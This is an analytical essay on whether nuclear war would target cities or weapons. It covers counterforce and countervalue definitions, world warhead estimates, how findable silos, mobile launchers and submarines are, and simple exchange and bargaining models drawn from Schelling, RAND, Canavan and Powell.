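# Would a nuclear war be aimed at cities? Counterforce, countervalue and the limits of strategic prediction

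## What do counterforce and countervalue mean, and what is in dispute?

Nuclear strategists distinguish two broad kinds of targeting. *Counterforce targeting* means aiming at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, such as missiles in silos, and the means of commanding them. *Countervalue targeting* means aiming at what an enemy society values, above all its cities, people and civilian industry. A common argument is that a rational state in a nuclear war would strike enemy weapons rather than enemy cities. Critics reply that states may have reasons to target civilians deliberately.

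*Deterrence* is the use of a threat to prevent an attack, as when one government leaves another alone because it expects ruinous retaliation. A *first strike* is the opening nuclear attack, for example a surprise barrage against the other side's bomber bases. A *second strike* is retaliation by surviving forces, perhaps from a submarine that was at sea during the first strike. *Damage limitation* means destroying enemy weapons, such as missiles still on the ground, before they are used, so that fewer reach one's own side. *Punishment* is a strike, or the threat of one, meant to hurt the enemy rather than disarm it, as when a state that has lost a city destroys one in return.

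The 1999 chapter *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* says American nuclear policy has two main aims, to deter a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally and to limit the damage if deterrence fails. The second aim, called damage limitation, matters only once someone has fired or is about to.

Sources disagree about which targets belong in each category. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, which the nuclear policy analyst James Acton (2023) quotes in *Two Myths about Counterforce*, describes counterforce as planning to destroy an enemy force's military capabilities, but the typical targets it gives are all connected with weapons of mass destruction or command. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, count any military site as a counterforce target. Trachtenberg (2023), writing in the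 *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, lists industrial capacity with urban areas as countervalue targets, whereas Acton reports that the US government regards war-supporting industry as a legitimate target. A tank factory in a suburb could therefore be classed as either, depending on the definition used.

### Who has the weapons, and how hard they are to find

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were about 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. They count a warhead as "deployed" if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

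| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

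These estimates vary in quality. The American figure builds on numbers the government has released, but *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) calls several of the others highly uncertain. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Outsiders also have less information than before, because New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

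Whether one state could disarm another depends only partly on these totals and a great deal on whether the attacker can find the launchers.

Missile silos are easy to locate because they don't move. Satellites can photograph them, and an attacker can work out their coordinates years in advance. Concrete and large numbers protect a silo force. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, and Lieber and Press judge that even a major Russian attack with current weapons would leave many of them intact. The missiles might also be launched before the attacking warheads arrive. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert on ballistic missiles.

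A mobile missile travels on a large vehicle and is protected because the attacker does not know where it has gone. A bigger bomb compensates poorly for not knowing the missile's location. Glaser and Fetter explain in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) that the distance *r* at which a blast produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield *Y*.

$$r \propto Y^{1/3}$$

An attacker needs eight times the yield to double the radius of a given blast pressure. One ton of TNT produces about 100 pounds per square inch at 10 metres, and a kiloton, a thousand times as much explosive, produces the same pressure at 100 metres. A mobile launcher that has driven for half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour may be 20 kilometres from where anyone last saw it, which is hard to make up for with a larger warhead. Cities are easier to hit because they are large and don't move. Glaser and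 Fetter note that a single warhead exploding at a relatively high altitude can level a target of that size without great accuracy.

Submarines at sea are usually the hardest nuclear launchers to find, but in port they are easy to find. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force and normally has one of its four boats at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. Submarines at sea may not always be so hard to find. Lieber and Press point out that Soviet submarines were vulnerable during significant periods of the Cold War, and they expect better sensors and more accurate weapons to make every kind of launcher more vulnerable.

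So the prospects for disarming an enemy depend heavily on which enemy it is. Glaser and Fetter thought the case for striking nuclear forces was stronger against a new nuclear state with a small arsenal than it had been against the Soviet Union, but they still found the option fairly unattractive. Acton holds that such strikes against China and Russia would not meaningfully limit the damage to the United States, because too much of their nuclear forces would survive.

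### The target and the purpose

A state's reason for firing a weapon is separate from what the weapon hits. Lieber and Press note in a footnote that a state might strike military sites "to punish, to coerce, to disarm, and more," although people often assume such attacks are meant to disarm. If a state loses a port city and responds by destroying an army base that has no part in the nuclear fighting, it has hit a military target in order to punish. If the same state fires at Russia's National Defense Control Center to stop launch orders from going out, its purpose is to disarm. A command post is a counterforce target on any of the definitions above, but this one is in downtown Moscow, a city of 13 million people.

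American policy shows why the distinction matters. As Lieber and Press describe it, the United States plans to aim only at military targets, even in reply to an attack on its own cities. It would strike the enemy's remaining nuclear forces to limit damage if it could destroy them, and otherwise strike military sites as punishment. Lieber and Press would keep the damage-limiting strikes but threaten enemy cities as punishment for the most extreme attacks on the American homeland. Both policies include punishment but differ over its targets, a difference that cannot be stated if "countervalue" is used as a synonym for "punishment". The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2023) comes close to using it that way when it describes the threat to cities as "punitive" and contrasts it with a counterforce approach.

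The two terms are also confused with the timing of a strike. Jamison (2022), in *Nuclear Targeting Methods and Modern Deterrence*, writes that counterforce targeting suits the state that uses nuclear weapons first and countervalue targeting suits the state that replies. That is a reasonable first guess about advantage, since a state that has already fired has emptied some of its silos, but timing is not part of either definition. A second strike can be aimed at military targets, as American plans provide, and Jamison himself wants to separate counterforce from the idea of a first strike.

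The most consequential confusion is between what a strike targets and how many people it kills. Counterforce strikes can also kill many people because of *co-location*, the presence of military, command or industrial targets in or near cities. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Will's summary of a talk by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez contrasts countervalue strikes on cities with counterforce strikes on launchers in remote areas, where few people live. Some launchers are in such areas, but others are close to cities. According to Acton, Russia has a mobile missile base within 30 kilometres of the centre of Novosibirsk, a city of 1.6 million, and the headquarters of China's missile forces is in Beijing.

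Keith Payne and three other former officials wrote that American policy is not to attack cities, and they quoted General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in 1986: "I will not fire a nuclear weapon into a city." Acton replied that Rogers was talking about short-range weapons for stopping an advancing Warsaw Pact army, so he almost certainly meant West German cities. Acton added that Payne's group also wants the United States to be able to strike the leaders in Moscow and their instruments of control, many of which are in cities. Payne's group can hold both positions only if "attacking a city" means attacking it in order to kill its inhabitants. They have a point under that narrow definition, but the strikes could still kill people who live in Moscow.

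The government under attack could not easily tell the difference either, because warning systems can track a missile but cannot detect the motive of the person who ordered the launch. Jamison writes that during the Cold War a counterforce attack would have looked to the Kremlin just like a countervalue one, and he thinks a nuclear-armed opponent could still make that mistake and reply in kind.

### Two arguments with a gap in each

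The argument for expecting restraint is short. In a nuclear war, the enemy's unused weapons are the chief danger to a state. Destroying some of them makes the state safer; destroying a city does not, and it gives the enemy a reason to answer in the same way. A rational state would therefore aim at the weapons. *Disarm, therefore spare cities.*

The opposing argument starts from a state that cannot disarm its enemy because some of the enemy's submarines and mobile missiles are out of reach. That state might still hurt its enemy to force it to stop, to show that worse will follow, to take revenge, or to leave it too weak to recover. Losing people and industry hurts a society most, and both are concentrated in cities, so on this argument the state would attack cities. The idea predates nuclear weapons. In 1921 the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet proposed bombing civilian populations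 to coerce their leaders, which Jamison calls essentially a countervalue attack.

Both arguments infer a target from a purpose, and each needs an extra premise. The argument from disarming works only if the attacker can find the weapons, and if the weapons and their command posts are far from cities. The argument from hurting assumes that the enemy's leaders would mind losing cities most. Payne and his colleagues doubt this of the leaders in Moscow, who they say care most about military power, political control and possibly their own lives. If they are right, a state that wanted to hurt those leaders would aim at the army, the security services and the leadership bunkers. Several of those targets are in or around Moscow, so attacking them would still hit the city.

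Both arguments can also hold at different times in the same war. Acton expects the United States to avoid striking military targets in cities during the opening salvos of a limited nuclear war, to give its opponent a reason to do the same. He expects that restraint to break down as the war goes on.

### Prediction, policy and effect

People who argue about city targeting are often answering different questions. Some predict what states would do, some argue about what states should threaten, and some estimate who would die, whichever targets the planners chose.

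Nuclear targeting is hard to predict because evidence is scarce. Targeting details are among states' most closely held secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025), and public statements about targets can be a form of signalling. North Korea is secretive about much of its nuclear programme but has occasionally named the places it would strike. Such threats are better evidence of what a government wants its enemies to believe than of what it would do.

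A nuclear policy has to be judged by its effects in peacetime as well as in war. A threat against cities might be worth making because it prevents an attack, even if carrying it out would serve no purpose. It might also cost less than a threat against military targets. In a rough illustration, Lieber and Press suggest that the United States might need a force of about 1,000 weapons to be sure that 100 high-yield warheads would survive an attack and could reach enemy cities. Retaliating against hundreds of military targets would take a larger force, since many are hardened and need more than one warhead each. These estimates are relevant to deciding what to build and what to threaten, but they are not a prediction of what a president would order.

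Effects depend on where the targets are, how large the weapons are, whether they explode in the air or at the ground, and which way the wind blows, not on the attacker's intention. Lieber and Press show how widely the three answers can differ. They expect that massive American retaliation under present doctrine would be formally aimed at military sites, they want Washington to threaten cities openly in the extreme case, and they believe millions of civilians would die under either policy.

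## Why would a rational state spare cities?

A government that has decided to fire nuclear weapons has two selfish reasons to spare enemy cities. Its warheads may save people at home if they destroy enemy missiles, but not if they destroy cities. Sparing cities also gives the enemy a reason to hold back. Neither reason requires concern for foreign civilians, so even a ruthless government could act on them.

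The economist Thomas Schelling thought that these reasons should be treated separately. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he wrote that a state attacks enemy forces to destroy them before they can hit its own cities, and spares enemy cities to keep them at its mercy (long extracts appear in the Isegoria blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic*, 2026). Someone can accept one reason without accepting the other. A state that cannot find the enemy's submarines might still want to hold the enemy's cities hostage, and one that has given up on bargaining might still aim at silos because hitting them is how its warheads protect it best.

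### Destroying missiles to save lives at home

By 1959, strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, were studying the first reason. In a memorandum that year, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, they grouped attacks on enemy forces with active and passive defences, such as interceptors and shelters, as ways to limit damage to the American population and economy. They then asked whether these measures were necessary or even feasible, and whether the United States should target cities or military forces.

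A small model shows how the reasoning works. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real pair of countries. State A has 500 warheads. State B has 400 silos, each holding one missile with one warhead. A warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability *p* = 0.8, and a warhead that lands on a city kills 100,000 people. A fires first, and B replies against A's cities with everything it has left. If A aims one warhead at every silo, the most it can expect to lose is

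$$L = 400 \times (1-p) \times 100{,}000$$

With *p* = 0.8, about 80 missiles survive and A loses at most 8 million people. If A fires only at cities, all 400 missiles survive and A loses up to 40 million. Each warhead that A aims at a silo rather than a city therefore saves an average of 80,000 people in A.

These figures are upper limits, because B would run out of crowded targets well before its 400th missile and some missiles would fail. The model also assumes that B's missiles are still in their silos when A's warheads arrive. If B launches on warning, A's warheads hit empty silos and A can still lose 40 million. An even chance of B launching on warning would raise A's expected loss from 8 million to 24 million, however accurate A's warheads were.

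### Keeping cities as hostages

Schelling's other reason is that a nuclear state can choose when to destroy a city. In the Second World War, bombers and blockades could hurt an enemy only at a limited rate, and the war tested which side could endure longer. A nuclear state can use its stockpile in an afternoon or spread its use over weeks. If it could destroy a city just as easily twelve or forty-eight hours later, and if the city's loss would make little difference to the enemy's forces in the meantime, then destroying it at once gives up the main threat that might bring the enemy to terms.

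Schelling found the idea in Thucydides. King Archidamus advised the Spartans to think of Athenian land as a hostage and to spare it for as long as possible, because people who still have something to lose are easier to deal with than desperate ones. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, applied the same thinking to a nuclear first strike. He argued that an attacker that left cities standing would have something to trade, and that the defender might hold its fire to save its cities. Kahn wanted the United States to study and prepare for that negotiation before any war began.

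Governments might do some of the bargaining through messages, but Schelling expected much of it to be tacit, with each side inferring the other's intentions from which targets it hit, which it conspicuously avoided and when it retaliated. If A destroyed B's missile fields but left B's largest city alone, despite having enough warheads left to hit it, B's leaders might work out that the city's survival depended on what they did next.

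The model can include this as a probability *r* that B spares A's cities as long as B's own are standing. A's expected loss after a strike on the silos is then multiplied by (1 − *r*), so with *r* = 0.5, the 8 million falls to 4 million.

| A's attack | B's missiles left | A's greatest loss | A's expected loss if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cities only | 400 | 40 million | 40 million |
| Every silo, *p* = 0.8 | 80 | 8 million | 4 million |
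| Every silo, *p* = 0.1 | 360 | 36 million | 18 million |

The top row stays at 40 million because B has no cities left to protect by holding back. (Strictly, A's 500 warheads might not reach every town in B, but the threat would have lost most of its force.)

A state can also face a choice between using warheads to limit damage and keeping them to hold cities hostage. After firing once at every silo, A has 100 warheads left, enough to kill 10 million people in B's cities. It could instead have used those 100 in the opening strike to hit a quarter of the silos twice. Only about 64 missiles would then survive, and A's greatest loss would fall from 8 million to 6.4 million. But A would have no warheads left to threaten B's cities, so B would have no reason to spare A's. On these numbers, A does better to keep the reserve whenever *r* is above 0.2.

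In the last row of the table, A cannot find most of B's weapons, so a strike with *p* = 0.1 leaves 360 missiles and reduces A's greatest loss by only a tenth. A still does better by aiming at silos than at cities, but most of the lives saved are now due to B's restraint, which A might get without attacking the silos at all.

A can also wait. Let *q* be the probability that B will fire all its missiles at A's cities even if A does nothing. If A waits, its expected losses are 40*q* million lives. If it strikes the silos and B shows no restraint afterwards, they are 8 million. Striking reduces A's expected losses only when *q* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is 0.2 when A's weapons work well and 0.9 when they mostly miss. Schelling thought that if the enemy were certain to fire everything at one's civilians, the argument for hitting its weapons at once would be conclusive. But if the enemy preferred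 to pause and negotiate, yet would rather fire its weapons than lose them on the ground, an all-out attack would "simply pull the trigger". A has a good reason to leave B's cities alone in either case, but whether it also has a reason to attack B's missiles depends on a guess about B's intentions.

### The case for Russia and the United States

The United States and Russia both have reasons of this kind to spare cities. Each could destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack on its own, and neither could safely rely on the other's promise not to. Russia has an added reason for caution if, as many specialists believe, American forces would have the advantage in an exchange of strikes on cities. Strikes on airfields and naval bases could also weaken an enemy's surviving forces as the war went on, because bombers have to land to refuel and submarines eventually need a port. That effect would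 take time, though, and a nuclear war might end before it mattered much.

Law and reputation also give states reasons to spare cities. Deliberately attacking civilians is illegal, and the United States has publicly said that it will not do so, so a reversal would lose it support at home and among its allies. Moscow has often broken legal limits and denied it, as the Soviet Union did while secretly developing biological weapons, but it could not plausibly deny firing a missile at Chicago. These concerns might well influence a government considering a single limited strike, but they seem unlikely to matter much once millions of people have died. The case for lasting restraint therefore depends mainly on damage limitation and the value of cities as hostages.

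Formal theory gives the prediction some support. Nakao's *Denial vs. Punishment* (2017) models a war in which two states choose in each period whether to attack the other's forces or the things it values. When the two sides are evenly matched, both attack forces in the early stage. The model concerns war in general and does not address whether either side could find the other's nuclear weapons.

### Could a disarming strike work?

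Much of the case for damage limitation depends on the value of *p*, and specialists disagree about it.

Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that nuclear arsenals had become much more vulnerable to attack. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* argues that technology has weakened the first two protections and arms reductions have weakened the third. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, thanks to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position. In their model of 400 silos, 364 missiles would survive at the 1985 rate and 40 at the 2017 rate. They conclude that plausible strikes could eliminate even an arsenal of 200 hardened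 silos, and that attackers could sometimes use low-yield weapons and kill far fewer people nearby.

They were more cautious about mobile missiles, which they still considered very hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile launchers. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can pass what they detect to commanders much faster.

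Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30 percent of the time over land, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found only 64 hours in which a satellite could have photographed all four at once. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage should not seriously threaten a nuclear deterrent.

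Radar works at night and through cloud, so it is the greater danger to mobile launchers. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost tens of billions of dollars to build and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each. Each one covers far less ground than the satellites in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

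An attacker would still have to recognise the launcher in the image. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite image, an attacker could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. A state might also keep some of its decoys and jammers out of peacetime exercises, so an attacker could not be confident that its tracking software would work in a war. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier research assumed states would operate their mobile missiles badly, and that simple changes in how they move and hide can keep the missiles safe today.

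Two campaigns in June 2025 gave the other side of the debate some evidence. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Israel combined years of infiltration, smuggled drones and air strikes to hunt Iran's mobile missile launchers. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and later waves only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. In the same month, Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them near Russian air bases and hit about 40 aircraft, including strategic bombers.

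Knocking out a third of the launchers was a remarkable result against conventional missiles, but it would be a poor one against nuclear missiles, because the remaining two-thirds could destroy many cities. Israel also had time to keep hunting for launchers between waves of Iranian fire, which an attacker might not have if the first wave of retaliation were nuclear.

China may be the most vulnerable of the large nuclear powers. CSIS calculates that none of its silos would survive an accurate American strike today, unless China fired the missiles first. It estimates that even if China puts many more mobile missiles on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive. Those warheads, at 425 kilotons each, would still devastate American cities. The estimate depends heavily on how China disperses its launchers, which China could change. The strike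 would also use up too many American warheads if Washington had to keep half of its deployed force in reserve against Russia. CSIS therefore considers damage limitation against China very difficult despite the American advantage. Acton's view that such a strike would not meaningfully limit the damage is compatible with most of this, since the disagreement is partly about whether a few dozen nuclear explosions on American soil count as limited damage.

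Submarines are even harder to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will materialise in the coming decades. Sanchez examined several technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only the use of AI to process sonar recordings improved detection, and only incrementally. Some analysts have suggested that radar satellites could spot the faint waves a submarine makes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran reply that even a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. Stefanick (2025) expects that, over time, new undersea technology will do more to protect these submarines than to threaten them.

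Missile submarines can sometimes be tracked. Lieber and Press report that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and CSIS describes China's current boats as about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones. Forecasts covering several decades also assume that research will not speed up too much. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible now but warns that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

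On present evidence, *p* is high for a missile that stays in its silo, uncertain for a mobile launcher and close to zero for a quiet submarine at sea. The attacker's minimum losses depend on the weapons that are hardest to find. If B also had one undetected submarine with 100 warheads, A could lose 10 million people even after destroying every silo.

### What has to be true

The argument's first premise is that the attacker can find the weapons, which is most plausible when a strong state faces a weak one. Even then, the attacker has to hit the weapons before the defender can launch them. The argument also depends on four other premises, and better sensors do little to establish any of them.

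The enemy's command system has to survive, because a government that has lost contact with its forces cannot order them to spare cities. Schelling worried that a defeated enemy might be desperate to surrender but unable to say so. He saw that destroying the enemy's headquarters might disorganise its attack, but might also kill the only people able to stop the war. Recent technology makes such a strike more tempting. In the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made nuclear command and communications systems especially vulnerable. Even with its command intact, a government might struggle to pause the fighting, because airborne bombers burn fuel, their crews tire, and the bombers may be easy targets once they land.

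Sparing cities also depends on the enemy doing the same. Critics of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who proposed the policy in a 1962 speech, pointed out that it suited the stronger side but needed cooperation from the weaker one, for which it made little sense. A weaker state that is losing its missiles may decide to use the rest while it can. Amid the noise and confusion, it may not notice that its enemy is sparing cities. American forces are less exposed to this pressure because, as Lieber and Press explain in their Atlantic Council paper, planners designed them to absorb an attack and retaliate later. A state with a small, vulnerable arsenal can't wait as safely. In the 1960s Soviet leaders openly scorned restraint. Schelling thought they had good reasons to talk that way in peacetime and might reconsider on the brink of war, but he was guessing. In a passage extracted by Isegoria,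 he admitted that there was no straightforward way to analyse a contest in which each side holds hostages.

The model also assumes that leaders care only about their own side's losses. It counts deaths in A and treats deaths in B as neither good nor bad. The *punishment weight* λ, which measures how much an attacker values one enemy civilian death relative to avoiding one death at home, is therefore zero. Schelling regarded the power to hurt as a source of bargaining strength, so a leader could follow much of his reasoning and still decide to destroy a city.

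The remaining premise is that war plans follow this reasoning. A leader under attack may have only minutes to decide and will probably have to choose from options that officers wrote years earlier. Sparing cities therefore requires a *city withhold*, a war-plan option that holds back strikes on cities so that the state can still use the threat to them in bargaining. Schelling warned that governments could not improvise the end of a thermonuclear war and would have to prepare for it in peacetime. If planners assign the same submarine's missiles to an air base and a city, and write no order that separates the two, a president may have no quick way to spare the city.

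## When would a rational state aim at cities?

A government that cares only about saving its own people has good reasons to leave enemy cities alone, but it might have other aims. Cold War analysts studied a range of them. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* describes six cases that RAND explored with a planning game. American objectives ranged from a minimal ability to punish the Soviet Union after an attack to a "splendid" first strike, which would leave the Soviet Union almost unable to reply. Each case covered what both sides would develop, buy, deploy and target over ten years.

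A state might attack or threaten cities to force concessions, deter an attack, get the most deterrence from a few weapons or slow a rival's recovery. These aims lead to different targets and timing, and some give the state a reason to spare the cities.

### What enemy deaths are worth to the attacker

The exchange model can include such aims through the punishment weight λ. If λ = 0.5, state A values the death of two civilians in B as highly as saving one of its own. Suppose that each of B's silos holds *m* warheads. A warhead aimed at a silo then saves an average of 100,000 × *mp* people in A. A warhead aimed at a city kills 100,000 people in B, which A values as highly as saving 100,000 × λ people at home. A therefore aims at the silo only if

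$$m p > \lambda$$

With one warhead in each silo and *p* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. With three warheads in each, it rises to 2.4, because each hit prevents three explosions in A. A second warhead aimed at the same silo is worth less, *mp*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 in the one-warhead case, because the first has probably destroyed the missile already. The table shows how A would use its 500 warheads against B's 400 silos if B showed no restraint in reply.

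| Punishment weight λ | Warheads at silos | Warheads at cities | A's greatest loss | Deaths in B's cities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 6.4 million | 0 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 8 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 40 million | 50 million |

When λ is zero, any chance of destroying a loaded missile is worth more to A than destroying a city. When λ is negative, perhaps because A's leaders respect the law or have a conscience, A would rather leave a warhead unfired than use it on a city.

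The result changes once B has fired. Its silos are empty, so *m* falls towards zero and A can no longer save anyone by hitting them. Even a weight of 0.01 then makes cities the better target. This result depends on A's preferences, and it doesn't establish whether leaders would still want revenge after deterrence had failed. B might also have kept some missiles back, in which case A would still have reason to fear another attack.

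Military targets near cities complicate the rule. Suppose A's leaders value lives in both countries equally (λ = −1), and destroying a launcher with one warhead would save an average of 80,000 people at home. They would strike the launcher if 50,000 bystanders would die, but not if 100,000 would. Leaders with a positive λ would count the bystanders' deaths as a further reason to strike.

### The weight in RAND's work

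American defence analysts used a similar weight, though mostly to study whether either superpower would want to strike first. *First-Strike Stability*, a 1989 RAND report by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, defines the term as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had compared how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike.

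The cost of a strike has two parts, as Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, explains in a note for Los Alamos National Laboratory. One is damage to the attacker's own side. The other is damage that the attacker wanted to inflict on the enemy but could not. Canavan takes a weighted sum of the two and credits the method to Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, a RAND report on missile defence. The cost of striking first is

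$$C_1 = \frac{(1-e^{-kS}) + L\,e^{-kF}}{1+L}$$

Here *F* is the number of warheads the attacker lands on the enemy's "value" targets, *S* is the number that come back in retaliation, and 1/*k* is roughly the number of value targets on each side. *L*, like λ, is the weight the attacker gives to damaging the enemy relative to protecting itself. The exponentials represent diminishing returns, since the five-hundredth warhead to land on a country destroys less than the first. The cost of striking second, *C*₂, has the same form with *F* and *S* swapped. When the ratio of *C*₁ to *C*₂ is low, striking first looks tempting.

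For small strikes between similar countries, minimising *C*₁ gives almost the same rule as the simpler model: the attacker starts aiming at missiles only when *m* × −ln(1 − *p*) exceeds *L*. The logarithm appears because Canavan spreads warheads smoothly over the targets instead of counting them one at a time. The term −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p* when *p* is small, and larger when *p* is high.

Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, gives an example in which half of each side's warheads are on vulnerable missiles, two to a missile, and *p* is 0.8. The attacker aims 26 percent of its warheads at the missiles when *L* is 0.6, and 37 percent when *L* is 0.3. The rest go to value targets, here meaning airfields, ports and assets the enemy would need for its recovery. A high *L* therefore indicates a preference for damage in general, not specifically for killing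 civilians.

The ability to find the missiles matters as much as the weight. Canavan's *Stability of Nuclear Forces Versus Weapons of Mass Destruction* models a state with 60 nuclear warheads facing an enemy with chemical or biological weapons. While the enemy's launchers are easy to hit, the nuclear state aims about 70 percent of its warheads at them and the rest, about 20, at value targets. Once the enemy disperses its launchers and the chance of a hit falls well below one half, nearly all 60 go to value targets. This shift comes entirely from the lower chance of hitting a launcher, since the nuclear state's preferences stay the same.

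In the same note, Canavan suggests that a state that would rather do damage than prevent it is in some sense "self-destructive or irrational". "Self-destructive" is fair, since in the table above A loses up to 32 million more of its own people when λ rises from 0.5 to 1. But such a state need not be irrational, because rationality in these models requires only that a government choose its targets consistently with its aims, even if they are monstrous. Canavan also concedes that adding damage to oneself and damage to an enemy is not formally a sound basis for either side's decisions, because the damage falls on different parties. Analysts usually set *L* at 1 or below, but Canavan sees no fundamental reason why they must.

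A more serious limitation is that the Los Alamos reports treat unused weapons as worthless once the exchange ends. In their models, a state under attack fires back because it has no other use for its missiles. Schelling's argument about hostages depends on a state being able to hold missiles in reserve to threaten cities it has not yet struck.

### Suffering as an end and as a means

λ can be positive for two different reasons. Leaders might want enemy civilians to suffer, out of hatred or a belief that the civilians deserve it, or they might not care about the suffering but expect it to get them something, such as a ceasefire.

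One way to tell these motives apart is to consider what would remove the reason to attack. If the enemy surrenders before the missiles are launched, leaders who want a concession now have no reason to fire, but leaders who want revenge still do. If the enemy evacuates a city, an attacker that wants to kill people no longer has a reason to attack it, but one that wants to destroy its factories does. Outsiders could predict the behaviour of either attacker, but they would need to know its motive.

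In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. An army can seize a province whether or not the defenders agree, but a government has to choose to give one up, and an attacker can use the *power to hurt* to influence that choice. This works only if the victim believes that complying will stop the pain, so most of the power's value lies in damage the attacker has not yet done.

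A fixed value for each enemy death represents this kind of coercion badly. If A can reach ten of B's cities, destroying one might convince B's leaders that A is serious while leaving nine under threat. Destroying all ten would leave A with nothing to bargain with. A coercive government might therefore place a positive value on enemy deaths in the first city and a negative value on those in the last. If the threat alone had already worked, the value would be negative for every city.

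### Trading blows

In 1962 Klaus Knorr and Thornton Read published *Limited Strategic War*, a collection of essays on how nuclear states might fight by striking each other's homelands a little at a time. In the starkest version, one side destroys a city and waits, and the other gives way or destroys a city in return. Neither can disarm the other, so the exchange tests their resolve and ends when one government decides that the dispute is not worth losing another city.

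The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into a formal game in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989). In the game, states with incomplete information about each other bargain in turns. A state applies pressure by inflicting limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more credible. The damage can have this effect because a government that cared little about the dispute would be less willing to risk retaliation. Powell's results suggest that states prefer relatively small, less destructive options.

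A simplified version with one strike and one reply shows why. Suppose that winning the dispute is worth *v* to A. A strikes once. With probability *s*, B gives way. Otherwise B strikes back, which costs A an amount *c*, and A gives way. Compared with conceding at the start, the strike is worthwhile for A if

$$s > \frac{c}{v+c}$$

If B's reply would cost A as much as the dispute is worth, A needs a better than even chance that B will give way. If both sides use much smaller strikes, so that the reply costs only a tenth as much, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. (A smaller strike might also be less persuasive, so *s* could fall as well. The smaller strike is still better for A unless the chance falls a long way.)

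A limited nuclear war is less likely to begin with the two sides trading cities, because a government looking for the smallest strike that would make its point could choose a remote air base, a warship or an explosion over empty land. Cities become more likely targets if those strikes fail to sway the enemy and each side feels it has to do more than last time. The option of a small strike also has a drawback, because a government that would never risk a city over a dispute might risk an air base.

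Powell argues in his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence theory that limited retaliation is fundamentally similar to *brinkmanship*, in which a state applies pressure by raising the risk of an unlimited war that neither side wants. In both strategies, a state shows its resolve by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, that a less determined state would avoid. With the exchange model's numbers, a 1 percent risk of losing 40 million people is an expected loss of 400,000, the same as the certain loss of four of the model's cities.

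### Threatening the worst

A state that only wants to prevent an attack may threaten cities even if the value it puts on killing the people in them, λ, is zero or negative, so the threat is weak evidence that λ is positive.

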